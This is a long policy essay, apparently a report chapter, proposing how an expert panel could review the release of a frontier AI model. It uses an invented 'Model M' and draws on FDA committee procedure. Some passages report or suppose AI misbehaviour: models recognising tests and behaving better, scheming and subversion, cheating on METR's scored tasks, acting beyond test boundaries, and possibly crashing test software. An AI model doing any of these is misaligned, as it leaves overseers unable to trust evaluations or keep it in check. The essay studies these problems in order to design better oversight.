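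Five members need clearance to read hazardous material, which in M's case is mainly details of unfixed software flaws, working attack methods and the biological test results. Background checks and a confidentiality agreement may be enough for material that belongs to the developer. Classified material requires government clearance, which can take months and may be closed to foreign citizens. The organisers should keep a standing list of cleared specialists instead of starting the process when a developer applies.

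The drawback of dividing the panel this way is that eight members have to rely on what five colleagues tell them. The chair is one of the five so that the group includes someone from outside the technical fields. The five also write a summary of what the evidence showed, how strong it was and where they disagreed about it, leaving out the dangerous details. If the other eight can't answer a question using that summary, they should treat the point as unproven. For the first five questions, an unproven point counts against the developer.

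## Assembling evidence the panel can check

An unproven point counts against Model M's developer, so the developer has good reason to give the panel plenty of evidence. But the members can't rerun the tests themselves, and an unreleased model has no independent literature like that available to NIH's panels. Outside testers therefore have to produce some of the evidence, which requires the developer to give them access to the model.

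### Six documents

The evidence file should contain six documents. The developer can write some of them, but someone outside the company has to produce or check part of each.

| Document | Who produces it | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | The developer; an outside laboratory repeats the most important ones with its own tests | A version of the model that rarely refuses, good tools and a large computing budget |
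| Tests of conduct | An outside evaluator | The model's raw reasoning, earlier versions from training, and training records |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Outside testers | The exact configuration proposed for release, and the filter's logs |
| Incident records | The developer; an outside investigator looks for omissions | Monitoring logs, internal messages and staff |
| Safety case | The developer; an outside reviewer tries to refute it | Every document that the safety case cites |
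| Summary for non-specialists | A writer whom the panel appoints and pays | The whole file, including the closed part |

A capability score means little unless the panel also knows the model's version, its tools, the number of attempts and how long the testers had. Testers often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A release panel should ask for 20 days, and if the testers get fewer, the file should list what they left out.

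Tests of conduct examine what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or goes beyond its task. Testers need to see its raw reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem, because a harmless-looking answer can hide a plan to mislead. They should also report how often the model misbehaved, not only how it compares with other models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in *Scheming research*, a list of its work. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it used for comparison, which is reassuring only if those models were safe enough.

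Testers have to attack the safeguards in the configuration that customers will get. They should start as ordinary customers and then try again with a description of how the filter works, since determined attackers may find that out. The logs show whether the developer's monitoring detected the attacks.

Incident records are the easiest documents for a developer to leave incomplete. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if the number is even roughly right, a panel that knew only about the publicised incidents would have badly underestimated how often such incidents occurred.

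Checking these records takes time. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A panel's investigator would do better with a few weeks and a random sample of logs small enough for people to read.

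The summary is for members such as the two chosen by lot. For each question, it should give the strongest evidence on both sides and explain how much the answer relies on the developer's unverified claims. The developer may correct factual errors but may not otherwise change the wording.

The organisers could borrow the file's format from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). It provides set interview questions for everyone from a company's leaders to the people its system affects, a scale for rating both the development process and its results, and a standard report. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried the process on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts about it. Both tools are far simpler than a frontier model, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the ratings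 would work for one. The interview questions are the most useful part, because test scores don't show whether a team was rushed or ignored a warning.

### The safety case

In a safety case, the developer starts with a main claim, such as "The system will not help attackers much more than existing tools do". The developer then divides this into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and states any assumptions. This lets a reader see which conclusions depend on a particular test.

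Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while the company's own staff were using it, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about it. Each claim needs different evidence, and testing a finished model can provide it only for the second. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify each of a developer's claims.

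The drawback is that the developer chooses the claims and will choose ones it can support. The panel's fixed questions limit this, since the developer must address all of them. An outside reviewer should also write the strongest case against release, and the file should include it in full.

The reviewer should look closely at any argument that several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and account monitoring misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But if the monitoring tends to miss the same requests as the filter, the figure could be as high as 5%. The developer has to test the safeguards together to find the actual figure.

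### Outside access at OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

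In September 2026, Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access."

OpenAI presented its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo would send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, would spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

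The assessors get much more access than earlier testers did. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all.

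Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes both terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

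Critics objected mainly that this was far less than Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate, and cited a footnote in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

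OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use a set process to get statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

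The critics are right about the promise, as Transluce itself states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The dispute has continued since the programme began. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the report deserves some caution, but it fits the terms Apollo had already published.

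A release panel needs employee-like access for only some of its work. Researchers interviewed for *Structured Access for Third Party Research* were often limited by too little access, but the access they needed varied greatly with the subject. Testers attacking M's safeguards need little beyond the release configuration. An investigator checking whether the developer has left incidents out of its records needs to read internal messages and talk to employees the company didn't choose.

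Transluce's agreement with OpenAI contains terms worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that are available only inside OpenAI. A release panel could not accept this, because every model it reviews is still internal when the panel reports, and a rejected model may stay internal. Developers should give up any right to block publication of such results when applying for certification.

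### Anthropic's version and who pays

Anthropic went further in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It has waived the right to block METR's publications and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

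METR is at the top of a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without permission. A panel reading a report from a lowest-level evaluator should ask whether the developer commissioned other reports and withheld them.

Even the top level of access has limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could still check a few claims about one model if the questions were fixed in advance.

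The evaluators' funding varies as much as their access. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already have a joint business group. The article also mentions an open letter in which evaluators objected to assessors having other major commercial dealings with the companies they examine. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

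METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that depending on them for access and computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying the companies "have all the bargaining power"; he wants laws that require outside evaluation. Without a law, a panel could still reduce that power slightly by appointing the evaluators and paying them from the same pooled fund as its members. A developer that disliked one evaluator's findings could not then simply hire another. The developer would still control access, but each refusal would leave its own file incomplete.

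### Why a model may behave differently after release

Testers may not bring out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user's question. Such a test would reveal little about a model that can run code for eight hours.

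The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The file should therefore give the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the cost of each.

For tests of conduct, the more serious problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a longer test of the same kind won't help. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and study records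 of what it did for the developer's own staff. Those records are the most valuable of the three because the tasks were real, though the staff may have used the model differently from the public.

The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But he also said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings.

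Finally, the tested system may not be the one that customers get. In an August post on outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI (2026) explained that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. That is the right way to answer M's question 1, but the result should not be used for question 2, which concerns M with its filter on. Using a result obtained with the filter on to answer question 1 is more dangerous, because a model that looks harmless behind a filter may be very capable once someone gets round it. Every result in the file should carry a label with the model version and the safeguards in force, and any change to either should lead to a new test.

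Testing with weaker safeguards also carries risks. Two of OpenAI's outside partners found that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. The panel's testers therefore need secure facilities as well as access.

### One model and three results

In June 2026 METR reported the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it scored them a third way. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

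The results range from less than a third of a 40-hour working week to nearly seven weeks. A panel with a 40-hour threshold would have placed the model below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two, even if everyone agreed on what the model did.

How to score a run in which the model fooled the scoring program depends on what the panel wants to know. If the panel wants to know whether the model can do useful work, the run should count as a failure, since a customer would have received nothing of value. If the panel is worried about attacks, counting every such run as a failure would understate the danger, because some of the same tricks could work on a real bank's computers. If the panel is asking about the model's conduct, the cheating is the relevant result, and the panel would want to know how often it happened.

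The drafting group should choose the scoring rule when it locks the questions. For M's question 1, for example, the rule has to cover a run in which M gets into a test network through a fault in the test software that no real bank would have. The file should also report the results under the other reasonable rules, so members can see how much the results depend on the choice.

### What a clean record can prove

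Even if M makes no unauthorised attempt in the 1,000 long tasks of question 4, its true rate could be about 0.3%. This figure is a rule-of-thumb estimate of the 95% upper bound. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

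If a model passes all 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs about one time in 20, and would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. If the model fails once in the 300 runs, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 different tasks and ran each ten times. If the model always does the same thing on the same task, they have 30 observations instead of 300, and the bound is about 10%.

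It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model detected that it was being tested in 270 of the 300 runs, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the bound for that behaviour is again about 10%. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks on safeguards, because attackers look for a method that works and then share it, rather than picking methods at random.

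The testers must also notice every failure. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.

Selective reporting can invalidate a test result. A developer whose model fails 1% of the time could run batches of 300 trials until one had no failures, then submit only that batch. It would have about an even chance of getting one within 14 batches. The file should account for every run of a test, including those the developer stopped early, discarded or repeated after a fix.

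### The public file and the closed annex

Some evidence would help criminals if the panel published it. For example, the method M used to break into a copy of a hospital network might work on a real one. Such details belong in a closed annex, which only the five cleared members and the summary writer can read. The annex should also hold test questions that evaluators want to reuse, since a developer could train its next model on them if they were published. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators need this protection as much as developers do, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to keep both sides' material private during a test.

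Trade secrets are harder to handle because a developer can describe almost anything as one. Anthropic's agreement with METR takes the better approach of naming a few narrow categories in advance. The developer would propose material for the annex, and the panel's chair would decide after hearing from the cleared members. Embarrassment should never be a reason to put material there. If the developer refuses to supply something even for the annex, the panel should publish the refusal and treat the point as unproven.

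METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on the developers' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and on private information about how the developers monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. This compromise probably persuaded developers to share more than they otherwise would have. But readers have to trust that what the developers held back wouldn't change the conclusions, and a release panel should not give a developer that much control over what it discloses.

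For every test in the annex, the panel must still publish who ran it, what it measured, the configuration, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the result with its margin of error, and whether the result met the threshold. It should also list each withheld item with the reason for withholding it, and describe any disagreement among the cleared members about what the evidence showed. Publishing this information would help an attacker little and would avoid the secrecy that critics object to in the criteria under Executive Order 14409.

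Much of the annex can become public later. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until users have installed the fix, and test questions need protection only while evaluators are using them. Each item should therefore have a date when the chair considers whether to release it. Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon may have to stay closed permanently.

### Model M's file

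The table shows what M's developer and the outside testers deliver. All the results are invented.

| Document | Contents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | With its safeguards off, M broke into 6 of 20 test networks. In a trial of attacks, 34% of volunteers succeeded with M, 30% with the best model on sale and 15% with the tools of 1 January 2026. An outside laboratory found no added chemical or biological risk. | 1, 2 and 6 |
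| Tests of conduct | An outside evaluator's report on 1,000 long tasks, with no unauthorised attempt | 4 |
| Attacks on the safeguards | In 1,000 hours, the best single method got usable help with 4 of 100 prohibited tasks | 3 |
| Incident records | Eleven minor incidents during internal use; an outside investigator read a sample of logs and interviewed 12 employees of her own choice | 4 and 6 |
| Safety case | Arguments on each question, a record of repairs for 140 of the 200 serious flaws that M found, and an outside reviewer's case against release | 1 to 5 |
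| Summary | Twelve pages by a science writer whom the panel appointed | All |

The trial had 500 volunteers in each of its three groups, and each volunteer made one attempt. M's advantage was 4 points over the best model on sale and 19 points over the older tools. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 9.8 and 24.2 points, just inside the limits of 10 and 25. Repairs exist for 70% of the flaws, short of the 90% in question 5.

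The file has some gaps that the panel can accept. For instance, the laboratory that tested M's biological skills had 18 business days instead of 20 and dropped one minor test. The members can consider this when they decide how far to rely on the laboratory's result.

The report on conduct has a more serious gap. The evaluator designed the tasks, but M carried them out on the developer's computers, and the logs list 1,040 runs. The developer removed 40 of them before passing on the transcripts. It says these runs ended early because the test software crashed. This may be true, but a model can also cause a crash by interfering with the test software. If any of the 40 runs contains an unauthorised attempt, M fails question 4.

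Because of this gap, the organisers should return the file and not start the review period until the evaluator has read all 40 transcripts. If the panel heard the case now and treated question 4 as unproven, it would spend weeks on a file whose most important missing piece may be on the developer's servers. If the developer no longer has the transcripts, the evaluator should agree with the drafting group on how to count a crash, then run 1,000 new tasks on computers that the developer doesn't control.

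## Holding the session and reaching a decision

Suppose the evaluator reads the 40 transcripts missing from the file on Model M, the invented example, and finds that a faulty test server caused every crash. The file is now complete, so the 13 members can meet to question the people who produced the evidence, agree on what it shows, and vote. The procedure matters because two panels with the same file could reach different findings if the members of one voted aloud in turn and the members of the other voted all at once.

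### From the presentations to the vote

The developer should speak first because it has the burden of proof, and it should answer the locked questions in order instead of giving a general talk about the model. The outside testers then present their results. The reviewer who wrote the case against release speaks last and gets as much time as the developer. Panel members question each speaker right after the presentation. The chair keeps a list of questions that nobody could answer and reads it out at the end of the first day, so the developer has a night to find the answers.

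Members of the public should comment after they have heard the evidence. On the second day of the FDA's meeting on generative AI, the open public hearing came before the invited presentations, so public speakers couldn't respond to anything the invited speakers said that day (*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, transcript, 2024).

After the public comments, the panel withdraws. The five cleared members explain what the closed annex shows, and then all 13 discuss the questions one at a time and draft an answer to each. Writing the draft before the vote lets members see exactly what they are voting on. The next morning, the chair reads the draft aloud for comment, as at an NIH conference. The developer may correct a figure that differs from the file but may not introduce new results, because nobody would have time to check them. The panel then makes corrections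 in private and votes in public. The whole session fits into two and a half days, the length of an NIH conference.

### What openness adds and inhibits

In an open session, speakers can contradict one another on the record. If M's developer says the filter stopped every attack, the testers in the room can object. The audience also hears nearly all the evidence the panel will use, so it can tell if the finding relies on evidence nobody presented.

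But people speak less freely in front of an audience. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA committees, cites earlier research in which people held back new ideas for fear of what their peers or an audience would think. On a release panel, a member chosen by lot might not ask what a term means, and a specialist might keep defending a position she no longer holds. This is the main reason to deliberate in private. However, outsiders then can't see why members changed their minds. The panel can partly make up for this by publishing anonymous ratings from each stage of the discussion.

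Whether the final vote should also be secret is a harder question. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) ask why nobody proposes secret ballots at the FDA, despite widespread worry about drug companies' influence. They use the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's distinction between two kinds of voters. Some gain or lose only if others learn how they voted, and a secret ballot frees them from that pressure. Others, such as shareholders, gain or lose from the result itself, so secrecy only hides them from critics. The FDA and its critics both tend to assume that experts with ties to a company share its interests, so both prefer open votes.

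The case for secrecy is stronger for AI. M's panel excludes shareholders, but its evaluation scientist may need a developer's permission to test the next model, and a secret ballot would protect her from retaliation. That protection would often fail because a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote, and 17 of the 38 FDA votes in Urfalino and Costa's sample were unanimous. A secret ballot would also prevent readers from connecting members' votes with their reasons. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ratings anonymous during deliberation and put names to the final votes.

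### Ways to reach a finding

The simplest method is unstructured consensus, in which members talk until they find wording that nobody rejects. *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, wrote a guide with more than 60 experts. The group sought broad agreement and let the chairs make the final recommendation when agreement was not unanimous. This works for a guide that the group can revise later, but in a release decision it would let the chair decide the most disputed cases. Members seeking consensus may also settle on vague wording, as critics said the UN panel did in its report.

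A recorded vote gives a clear answer and shows who supported it. Robert Califf, when he was FDA commissioner, wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* He thought they reduced a meeting to a yes-or-no decision on one question and that the experts' discussion mattered more. Worst Pills, Best Pills replied that without a vote, the agency or the company could more easily interpret the discussion in its own way or disregard it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* also recommends keeping votes. Califf's objection applies less to a release panel, which answers several questions and chooses among four findings. The panel also has to give the developer an answer, so it must vote at some point.

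The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated questionnaires. RAND, a US research organisation, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Because they don't know who gave which answer, they can't defer to a famous colleague.

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a modern version. Fourteen experts considered how to apply the principles of research ethics to trials of AI that screens patients without a specialist. They completed two anonymous surveys and then met online. The organisers counted 80% agreement as consensus. Nine statements reached that level, two had moderate support, and four divided the experts. Only ten of the 14 rated the statements in the survey, so eight people were enough for a consensus. The process took six months, which is too slow for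 a release review, but a drafting group could use it to set its standard thresholds each year.

In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi for medical decisions. In the RAND/UCLA method, members read a summary of the research and privately rate how appropriate a treatment is for a particular kind of patient, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). They then meet, look at how the ratings are spread, discuss the differences and rate again in private. The moderator doesn't push them to agree.

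This method suits a release panel best because it combines private judgement with discussion, which seems to help. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) applied a statistical model to transcripts of FDA committee meetings and found that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of decisions. It also found that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership did not always improve outcomes, so organisers should not expect too much from any procedure.

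### A rating worked by hand

The RAND/UCLA method has a formal test for disagreement, with cut-offs that depend on panel size. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual cut-offs. A panel of 11 to 13 members disagrees if at least four ratings are from 1 to 3 and at least four are from 7 to 9. It agrees if no more than three ratings fall outside the third of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median. Some sets of ratings meet neither definition.

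A median of 7 or more without disagreement counts as support, and a median of 3 or less without disagreement counts as rejection. Any other result is uncertain.

M's panel uses the method on question 2, which asks how much M adds to what attackers can already do. Members rate the statement "The trial shows that M stays within the limits" from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). All the ratings are invented.

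| Statement | Ratings, in order | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round: M stays within the limits | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| Second round: within the limits for one attempt | 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 0 | 10 | Supported, with agreement |
| Second round: within the limits for repeated attempts | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Uncertain |

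In the first round, the median of the 13 ratings is 7, which would normally mean support. But four members gave very low ratings and seven gave high ones, so the test shows disagreement. When the chair asks for reasons, the four explain that each volunteer in the trial made only one attempt, while a real attacker would keep trying. If the success rates on a single attempt were 37% and 27%, the 10-point gap would grow to about 14 points over three independent attempts.

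The members had been rating two different claims, so the chair splits the statement. They now agree about single attempts, which the locked threshold measures. For repeated attempts, five of the 13 ratings fall outside the middle third, which is too many for agreement, but too few are at the extremes for disagreement. The panel can't fail M on repeated attempts because the threshold doesn't cover them. It can report this gap, and the drafting group can cover repeated attempts in its next set of questions.

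The method is good at finding such misunderstandings, but its standard is too low for approving a release. A statement could win support with seven high ratings, three middling ones and three very low ones. The final decision therefore needs a vote with a higher threshold.

### Voting at the same moment

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons as they went. The agency then had them vote simultaneously. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that early votes might influence later ones, and that a remark during the voting might change how members understood the question. The chair should therefore settle the wording and encourage a full discussion before the vote, and nobody discusses the question during it. Afterwards, someone reads each name and vote into the record, and members may explain their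 votes.

Two studies of the change suggest that the FDA's concern was justified. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs. The committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted together. This difference alone doesn't prove that members followed one another, because the questions they voted on in turn may have been easier. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model to separate following from other causes of agreement. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn would have been different if the member had ignored the earlier ones.

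In the same model, 55% of temporary members were open to influence, compared with 38% of regular members. A panel convened to review a single AI system consists entirely of temporary members, so it may need simultaneous voting even more than an FDA committee does.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After the change to simultaneous voting, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions they directed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Members probably discussed more because they could no longer hear their colleagues' votes before casting their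 own, so they had to ask questions beforehand.

The same study looked at how many drugs were withdrawn or discontinued for safety or effectiveness problems after the committees had recommended them and the FDA had approved them. This happened to 6 of the 70 drugs reviewed under voting in turn and 5 of the 145 reviewed under simultaneous voting. Eleven drugs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's fuller analysis. The evidence on boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warnings, is stronger. Among drugs that went on sale without one, 14 of the 43 reviewed under voting in turn later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under simultaneous voting. But every committee changed procedure at once, leaving no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at around the same time, so the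 new procedure may explain only part of the improvement.

Even when panel members vote simultaneously, they speak in turn beforehand, and the order may affect the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 at which the vote was split. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to vote in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. Perhaps the early speakers had already shaped the majority's view. A release panel can reduce this influence by having members give a rating on each question before they discuss it and by drawing lots for the order of speakers.

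### How many votes to require

A simple calculation shows the effect of a voting rule. Suppose each of the 13 members has a 70% chance of judging an AI model correctly, independently of the others. This figure is a guess, set below the about 80% that Newham and Midjord's estimates imply for an FDA member's private judgement because the evidence on frontier AI is less mature. The chance that at least *k* members judge correctly is the sum, from *j* = *k* to 13, of C(13, *j*) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3¹³⁻ʲ, where C(13, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from 13. If the model is unacceptable, a vote to clear it is a mistake, so swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives the chance that at least *k* members vote to clear it.

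In the last two columns of the table, the members do not always judge independently. In 30% of reviews, all 13 follow the same reading of the evidence, and that reading is wrong 30% of the time.

| Votes needed | Acceptable model cleared, independent | Unacceptable model cleared, independent | Acceptable model cleared, some shared readings | Unacceptable model cleared, some shared readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
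| 7 of 13 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| 9 of 13 | 65.4% | 0.4% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| 13 of 13 | 1.0% | under 0.001% | 21.7% | 9.0% |

When members judge independently, requiring nine votes instead of seven nearly eliminates wrongful clearance, but the panel then rejects about a third of acceptable models. If members sometimes share a reading, the same change lowers wrongful clearance only from 13.4% to 9.3%. Of that 9.3%, about 0.3 points (0.7 × 0.4%) come from reviews in which members judge independently, and 9 points (0.3 × 30%) come from reviews in which they all make the same mistake. Even requiring unanimity would not remove those 9 points, because members who all make the same mistake vote the same way.

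A stricter voting rule cannot correct for bad evidence that every member shares. Reducing shared readings from 30% to 15% of reviews would lower wrongful clearance under the nine-vote rule to 4.8%, a far larger improvement than requiring unanimity would bring.

M's panel is especially exposed to this problem because eight members rely on a summary of the annex that the other five write. If those five misread a test, all 13 probably will. The five should therefore write down their own conclusions before they confer, and two outside laboratories should run the most important tests with different tools. The reviewer's case against release also helps, because it gives members a second interpretation of the file.

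### Which mistake is worse

A panel can err by clearing an unacceptable model or by refusing an acceptable one. When members vote independently, requiring nine votes for clearance instead of seven prevents about 6 wrongful clearances for every 100 unacceptable models and adds about 28 wrongful refusals for every 100 acceptable ones. If half of the models under review are unacceptable, the nine-vote rule is better when a wrongful clearance does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only one model in five is unacceptable, it must do more than about 19 times as much harm. Shared readings don't change these ratios, because both rules give the same result when all members vote the same way.

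For a model with strong cyber skills, a ratio of 19 is plausible. A wrongful clearance could contribute to an attack that shuts down hospitals, while a wrongly refused developer can usually return with better evidence a few months later. The ratio is higher for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. But refusal also does harm if network defenders lose a tool they need, and this harm is harder to notice. The FDA study could count drugs that proved dangerous after approval, but not good drugs that committees had advised against, because those rarely reached the market. A panel will also hear far more about its wrongful clearances than its wrongful refusals, which may gradually make it too cautious.

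Nine votes is a sensible requirement for M. A panel reviewing a less capable model that its developer could easily withdraw might require only seven.

### Ties and thin evidence

The panel should require nine votes to clear a model, however many members are present. If illness reduces the panel to 12 members and they split six to six, the model is not cleared, because the developer has the burden of proof. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, although the record should show it separately. In the larger study, abstentions made up only 2.5% of FDA votes.

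The ballot should offer three choices: yes, no because the risk is too high, and no because there is insufficient evidence. If fewer than nine members vote yes, the panel should give the more common reason for voting no as its own. If the two reasons are tied, it should cite insufficient evidence.

The nine-vote rule shouldn't apply to a new danger raised under question 6. If seven members think the evidence for the danger justifies another test, the panel should delay its finding, since a needless delay of fixed length is a smaller mistake than ignoring a serious warning.

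### Minority statements

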